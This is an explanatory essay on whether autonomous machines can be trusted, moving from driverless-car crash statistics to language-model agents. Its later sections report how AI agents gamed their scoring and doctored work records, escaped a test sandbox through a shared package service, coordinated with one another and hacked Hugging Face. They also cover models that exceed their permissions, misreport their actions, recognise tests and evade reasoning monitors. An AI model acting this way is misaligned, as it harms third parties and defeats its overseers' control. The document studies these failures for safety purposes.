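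*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and the safety of larger agents built on top of the predictor as issues the argument does not cover. The last matters most here because the adviser is easy to turn into an agent. The 2025 paper describes how a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have another program carry out each answer. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions.

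LawZero now has the money to test its assumptions. Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million) in September 2026. The money will pay for more researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

### Control without approving every step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI without a new kind of machine. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how most organisations work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give people time to adapt. Organisations can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to stop it, so a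 person doesn't have to approve each action. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations also have a commercial reason to take these measures, since an unreliable system is bad for business.

Knight Capital is a good test of this view. A limit on orders is the kind of ordinary method that Narayanan and Kapoor trust, but Knight hadn't installed one, despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

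By 2026 the leading companies had moved far towards building agents. A language model in a chat window is close to what Karnofsky wanted, since it displays an answer and a person decides what to do. The same model becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a command line. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate advice from action, but this also means they can easily join the two. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone had a credible way to make them safe, and concludes that it has not come true.

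Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking an hour of the agent's work then takes 33 minutes. With ten agents it takes more than five and a half hours, so the person has to approve most actions unread or let the agents run without asking. Gwern saw signs of this in the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and operational pressure was slowly turning human control into a rubber stamp.

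Bengio regards autonomous agents as the central threat. In the Korea Times interview *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform that July, and called for treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. Even an adviser that worked perfectly would not remove the need for such treaties and institutions, because developers could still choose to build agents instead.

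## Driverless cars: trust from counted miles

Passengers in a driverless taxi have to trust a machine that acts by itself, because a person can't approve each turn of the wheel. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs the most established driverless taxi service in the United States. Nobody can predict every manoeuvre its cars will make, and there is no proof that the cars are safe. The main public evidence for trusting them is their record of miles driven and crashes.

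### How the car decides what to do

A typical driverless car repeats three steps many times a second. First, it works out what is around it. Waymo's cars do this with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Neural networks trained on examples turn the measurements into a list of cars, people and signs. Other networks, trained on recorded traffic, then forecast where each road user may go next. Finally, a planner compares possible paths and picks one that makes progress without getting too close to anything. Developers differ in how much of the planning they write as rules and how much they leave to training.

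Suppose a cyclist ahead is approaching a parked van. The planner slows down if the forecast gives a 30% chance that she will swing into the car's lane, but it may overtake if the chance is 1%. A change to the learned forecast can therefore change what the car does even if the planner's rules stay the same.

Waymo allows its cars to drive only in areas and conditions it has approved, called their operating envelope. In an ambiguous situation, a car can also request information or advice from a person called a remote assistant.

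### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car's death rate is r per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

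n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If the cars were at least as dangerous as human drivers, they would have at most a 5% chance of driving this far without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that distance.

That minimum assumes the fleet kills nobody. A single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that researchers would need to see about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would show that driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

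A company therefore can't build up this record before the public starts using its cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year its service opened there. The first passengers had to rely on something else, such as the company's tests and its safety case.

The conditions in which the miles are driven also matter. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, objected to a simple reading of the RAND figures because the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles on dry, empty roads is little evidence of how safely a car drives in busy city traffic in the rain.

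By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But they don't pass the test, because in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

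### When the software changes

The formula treats all the miles as if they were driven by one unchanging driver, but Waymo keeps replacing its software. Miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the new one is at least as safe.

In late 2025 Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week. Suppose a new release had three times the death rate of human drivers and ran for ten weeks. It would cause 0.65 deaths on average over those 20 million miles, so there would be about an even chance that nobody would die and the problem would go unnoticed. If Waymo restarted its count with each major release, it would need more than two and a half years at that pace to reach 275 million miles.

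Waymo replies that researchers often pool different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study devices such as automatic emergency brakes. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, and that it evaluates every release separately before using it. The pooled record is fair evidence of whether Waymo has reduced crashes so far, but it is weaker evidence about next month's software, for which passengers depend on the company's own evaluation.

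### What the record shows

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. For the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, it reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%. The reduction varies with the type of crash:

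| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The figures count vehicles that crash rather than crashes, which avoids a common mistake. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles with the one-in-200 figure would make it look twice as dangerous as these drivers.

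The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance can affect the result noticeably. Waymo uses an exact method based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary by chance. For 3 crashes, it gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with an injury, and for these the same calculation gives a narrower range of 79% to 85%.

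An earlier version of this comparison, by Kusano and colleagues, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. But Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that this research still came from Waymo.

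The best outside check is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, who have submitted it to a journal. They used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or possibly for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is between about 60% and 76%, but this range doesn't cover errors of judgement in reading the reports.

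Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This helps explain the weakest result in Waymo's table, since careful driving can only partly prevent a car from being hit from behind.

The two studies differ most in Austin. The IIHS found a crash rate there 4% higher than that of human drivers, though Carrier Management notes that the sample was small, while Waymo reports an 84% reduction. In San Francisco, where Waymo has driven much further, the IIHS found a 35% reduction and Waymo reports 90%. The results differ partly because Waymo's figures cover only crashes with an injury and run to 2026. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the IIHS results. Both studies found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers overall,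 but the size of the difference depends on what they count.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Alcohol alone was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The objection is fair but probably doesn't reverse the result. If excluding impaired drivers halved the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below that halved rate.

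Waymo compares its cars with an attentive driver in individual cases. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that a fully attentive person would have hit her at about 14, according to Waymo's model. An impact at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. However, the model puts the human driver "in this same situation", and a careful person who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been driving more slowly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

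Waymo also drives in easier places. Jacobs notes that half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. None of the cities it covers gets much snow.

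Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its figure for human injury crashes to account for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Some Waymo cars are also empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower than that of human drivers, without any correction for underreporting.

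These replies are mostly convincing for crashes, but they don't cover dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching a child adds miles to the record but no crash. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo had also designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports that, with this software, a car would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while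 the lights were still flashing.

The two features had worked together until the forecasts changed. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July, but the fault didn't exist yet, so it could not have shown up in those miles.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Cameras on the buses recorded others, and the police issued 12 citations that Waymo later linked to the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that earlier, similar incidents were likely because the cars were covering so many miles. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. None of these incidents caused a collision.

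The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Austin's school district had recorded Waymo's 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school.

At least one later case had a different cause, an error by a human assistant. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

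In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The engineers seem to have corrected the fault they found, but that didn't guarantee the cars would stay stopped for every school bus.

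### A flood and a closed freeway

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and equipment going back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, this weakness may have gone unnoticed for years because the cars rarely met the conditions that would expose it.

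A later recall covered cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo again restricted where its cars could drive while it developed new software.

In both cases the company first limited the conditions in which its cars could drive and left the repair for later. Such limits are quick to impose and don't require engineers to understand the fault completely, but they work only for conditions the engineers can recognise beforehand, such as heavy rain or a type of road.

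These faults also show a weakness in the confidence intervals, which assume that crashes happen independently. One driver's misunderstanding of the school bus rule is a danger on one route, but a faulty software release can put the same misunderstanding into thousands of cars overnight. Shared software also let Waymo update the whole fleet in 12 days, which nobody could do with human drivers.

### When a record can stand in for prediction

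Waymo's record is useful for prediction because its cars make the same kind of trip repeatedly. They have had enough crashes to estimate a rate, and future trips will mostly resemble past ones. The estimate is less reliable in a new city or in snow. Such an estimate would mean very little for a machine given a task nobody had attempted before, such as redesigning a country's power grid.

Counting failures is also an acceptable way to measure risk only if each failure does limited damage. Waymo's estimate of its injury rate comes from about 183 injury crashes, which society tolerates partly because human drivers would have had about 1,000. Nobody could have learned the risk of igniting the atmosphere this way. Even for cars, the record covers only crashes that happen one or a few at a time. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new danger, and an attacker who took over a whole fleet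 could cause more harm in an hour than the cars had done in years.

For a record to justify trust, somebody has to see the failures and count them. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of driverless cars, and Austin's buses happened to carry cameras. The Post Office's Horizon system also ran for years, but people mistook its errors for theft by the subpostmasters, so its bad record seemed good. The count for driverless cars is still incomplete because companies don't have to publish their mileage. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

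Finally, the machine must behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted, so years of good test results did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. Waymo's record largely avoids this problem because it comes from ordinary trips on public streets. The problem is harder to avoid with language models, some of which can recognise a test without being programmed to.

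## Language-model agents: what their makers did not foresee

A driverless taxi makes the same kind of trip repeatedly, but a language-model agent may repair a website and then book flights. Its developers wrote almost none of the rules behind its choices. They trained a network until it scored well, then connected it to tools. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing agents when they broke into another company's computers, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for or expected.

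### Training in place of writing

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it produces a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training then applies the same correction an enormous number of times. It compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and moves each weight, w, slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable:

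new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the error, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual word. The error is about 1.61 if p was 0.2 and about 0.69 if p was 0.5. The term ∂L/∂w measures how fast the error rises as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. Developers write this rule and choose the text, but they don't set the weights by hand.

The result is a network that can continue almost any kind of text. To turn it into an agent, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces whatever behaviour led to a high score, whether or not the developers intended it.

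Suppose an agent has to write programs that pass a set of checks. It succeeds 60% of the time when it writes the program properly and 95% of the time when it tampers with the checks. At first it tampers in only 1 attempt in 100. In a simple model of training, each round makes a method more common in proportion to its success rate, so the odds of tampering grow by a factor of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, per round. After 10 rounds the agent tampers in half its attempts, and after 20 rounds in 99% of them. Nobody told the agent to cheat, and a developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

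A network's weights are just numbers. Researchers can link some patterns inside a network to recognisable ideas, but they can't yet determine its goals by inspecting it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from the claim that engineers grow modern AI rather than crafting it, and that they understand the growing process but not what it produces. Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI likewise to end up with preferences that fit its training but, once it has new options, lead it to do things its makers did not want. They conclude that a superhuman AI built this way would kill everyone.

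Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued nearly the opposite in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, which holds that training produces a largely predictable character. They argue that evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, through their genes, whereas developers can adjust every weight in a network after every mistake and rerun it in as many situations as they like. They also point out that the brain's reward system, though crude, fairly reliably leads people to care about their friends and families.

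Someone who asks a leading model for help with a tax form can be nearly sure it will politely try to help, even though they can't predict a sentence of its reply. But developers have trained their models heavily on ordinary requests like this. It's harder to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, or after a small change to that training.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

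*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, describes a case the researchers came across by accident. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a little extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

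On eight questions the team had selected, it classed about 20% of the answers as misaligned. Some were claims that AI should enslave people, and others were dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions, so the 20% figure shouldn't be read as a general rate.

The comparison groups are the most informative part of the experiment:

| Extra training | Answers to unrelated questions |
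|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Misaligned about 20% of the time |
| Secure code | Almost never misaligned |
| The same insecure code, which the user had requested for a security class | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase | Misaligned only when the phrase appeared |

The insecure code can't have caused the change by itself, since the model trained to write it for a security class stayed normal. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the first case was quietly harming the people it worked for. The changed model also refused openly harmful requests much more often than a model trained to accept them, so it hadn't simply lost its inhibitions.

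Few people in the field had expected this. Before publishing, the team gave a list of possible results, including the real ones, to other researchers, who rated the real ones as highly surprising.

A plausible explanation, suggested by later work, is that the extra training on insecure code made one of the characters already in the model more prominent. A model that learns to continue all kinds of human text also learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

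Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether the change could have been predicted. They found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. They also varied the pace of the training to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming more broadly misaligned, and found no strong example of this. A developer might therefore be able to predict which questions will get misaligned answers, but only if they already know about the problem and measure for it.

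The same thing can happen without anyone choosing bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage work and deceive people in unrelated tests. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the misconduct in the other tests disappeared.

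If this explanation is right, training produces a fairly coherent character, much as Belrose and Pope would expect. But a developer who tries to change one habit may also change the character, and will find out only by asking the model questions that seem unrelated to the habit.

### The agents that broke out of a test

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it. OpenAI switches off some of its safeguards for the test to measure the most the model can do.

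OpenAI relied on isolating its agents. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to be separate from the internet and the company's other systems. The agents could reach a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of them discovered they could use a shared service to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. There they found passwords and access keys that people had exposed by mistake. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, using these passwords and keys along with weaknesses in the platform's systems. They copied private source code and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems.

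OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

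These agents write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could compare their actions with their stated reasons. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success in any of their tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check the record of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. They therefore aimed to learn how the scoring worked and find a way to fake or erase parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly because they thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the scoring.

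OpenAI says the agents had a simpler motive and were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. The two accounts overlap, and each may be true of some of the 700 agents. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal, which fits better with Wijk and colleagues' account.

The agents were also wrong about the scoring, which didn't check for cheating in the way they thought. Even someone who knew that the agents wanted a high score, and exactly how OpenAI awarded it, would have seen no reason for them to attack another company. Predicting the attack also required knowing about the agents' mistake.

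The agents worked for the group as well as for their own scores. One that had joined the board early handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that this was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. The company believes that this habit spread to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded it there.

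Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their inquiry at length. They spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how training had led to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they say they point out every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts to study, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

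### Warning signs

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The combination was unusual, but OpenAI had at least some evidence of each part beforehand. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs couldn't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

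The persistence was deliberate, and similar message boards had appeared two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team noticed some of the activity around this time |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
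| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, after taking control of it | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. It had closed the weakness they had used to take control of the service, but they found others. The incident responders hadn't understood that the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

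Signs had also appeared during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy, and got a good score, so training made such copying more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model. The company usually corrects such faults when it finds them, but it had missed these.

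The isolation failed partly because agents used the shared service both to communicate with each other and to reach the internet, so this one component let them past two barriers that looked separate. A plane crash can also defeat several of a bomb's safeguards through a part they share, but it does so by chance, whereas an agent can search for that part.

OpenAI learned of the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. It stopped the tests and, by 25 July, had stopped all use and training of the research model. It has since added separate layers of network controls and begun to extend the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to training and tests. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.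 It made that estimate in hindsight, but a real incident tested the system on 20 September, when an agent in training got round its restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's plan, staff have 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false, after which they are expected to pause the work.

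One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI then based a test on what had happened. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 flagship model, states that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

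The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got a very different result for the same model. It ran simulations in which Astra could carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which had faced a smaller set of tests.

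The tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Completing an attack also takes skill, and some of the increase may only reflect Astra's greater skill. But anyone who had relied on the 0% would have expected Astra to stay within its limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the institute's simulations it did so less often. In September OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out its safety tests, a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

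The institute added that Astra might have behaved differently because it could tell that the settings were simulated. This possibility weakens any test of a language model. A model that takes a situation for an exercise might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because nothing real is at stake.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models in that study are now old. OpenAI's tests found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi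 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real situations of a certain kind. If it can't recognise tests, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, it will fail only about 1 test in 2,000, and its developers will need about 6,000 tests for the same chance of seeing a failure. They can't correct for this exactly, because they don't know what share of tests the model recognises. The few tests it doesn't recognise may also be the mildest, since dramatic temptations are the easiest to spot as artificial.

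In an extreme case from the insecure-code experiment, a model misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared, so it would pass any number of tests that left out the phrase. Betley and colleagues put that trigger there on purpose, and nobody has shown that ordinary training creates one, but their result shows that a badly behaved model can still give good answers throughout a test.

Developers can make their tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating the company's own use of its coding tool. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning to partly check what it is trying to do. This would have worked well in July, because the agents planned their deceptions openly and made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, although they tried to doctor the records of their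 actions. Developers can't count on this to continue, since Astra was better than its predecessor at getting past monitors that read its reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests.

### Rules, judgement and safety cases

The companies also publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, ranks the company's own rules above those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's rules above the user's requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Beyond those prohibitions, Anthropic mostly wants Claude to have good values and use good judgement.

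Anthropic explains this choice as a trade-off. People can predict what a rule requires and see when a model has broken it, and manipulative users find it harder to argue a model out of a rule. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and a rule followed rigidly can do harm in a case nobody foresaw. Anthropic also worries, reasonably given the insecure-code experiments, about what else a model learns from a rule. If training made Claude recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when it didn't help the person, Claude might become an assistant that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

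The value of predictability depends on the task. Suppose an agent has to free space on a full server and finds some old backups. If a rule forbids deleting backups, it will stop and ask, and the owner knows this in advance. An agent with good judgement might see that the backups are duplicates and delete them, and be right 99 times in 100. The owner of a small shop may prefer the second agent. A hospital wouldn't, and a company whose agents make a million such decisions a day would lose something valuable in about 10,000 of them.

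The events of 2026 suggest that writing a clear rule is easier than getting an agent to follow it. The ExploitGym instructions limited the agents to the intended weakness, and the agents discussed this restriction at length before working round it. In some of the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried on attacking after being told that anything not listed was off limits. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of bounds, then excused it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Outsiders can use a published specification of this kind to say that a model has misbehaved, but they need other evidence to show that a model follows it.

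Instructions still make a difference. The agents in July ran without the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In OpenAI's early experiments, adding both could reduce the rate at which models attacked infrastructure outside their task by more than a factor of 100.

Developers could bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate over safety cases for the most advanced AI as still young, although other safety-critical industries have long relied on them. Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a safety case could use into four types. A developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged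 it safe.

OpenAI can no longer argue that its best models are too weak to be dangerous in computer security, because it rates them as able to find and exploit serious flaws without human help. It relied on controls for its ExploitGym tests, and they failed. To argue that a model wouldn't try to cause harm, a developer needs tests of its conduct, which are harder to trust when the model may recognise them. The same doubt applies to an AI adviser, as Wijk and colleagues found when they had to use one of the attackers' own models to study the attack.

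A safety case can't remove these weaknesses, but writing one forces a developer to state its assumptions. A case for the July tests would have had to include a sentence such as "agents cannot communicate with one another or reach the internet through the package service". By then, OpenAI had records of agents doing both, so a reviewer with access to those records could have rejected the sentence before the tests resumed on 7 July.

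### The release that OpenAI called off

In one case, tests stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

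The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits, and persistence had also contributed to the July attack. Customers want agents that don't give up easily, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, but held it back anyway. The model failed OpenAI's tests, so the tests had some value. A failure is also easier to interpret than a pass. If GPT-6.1 Astra recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them, it would have behaved worse in ordinary use than the results suggested.

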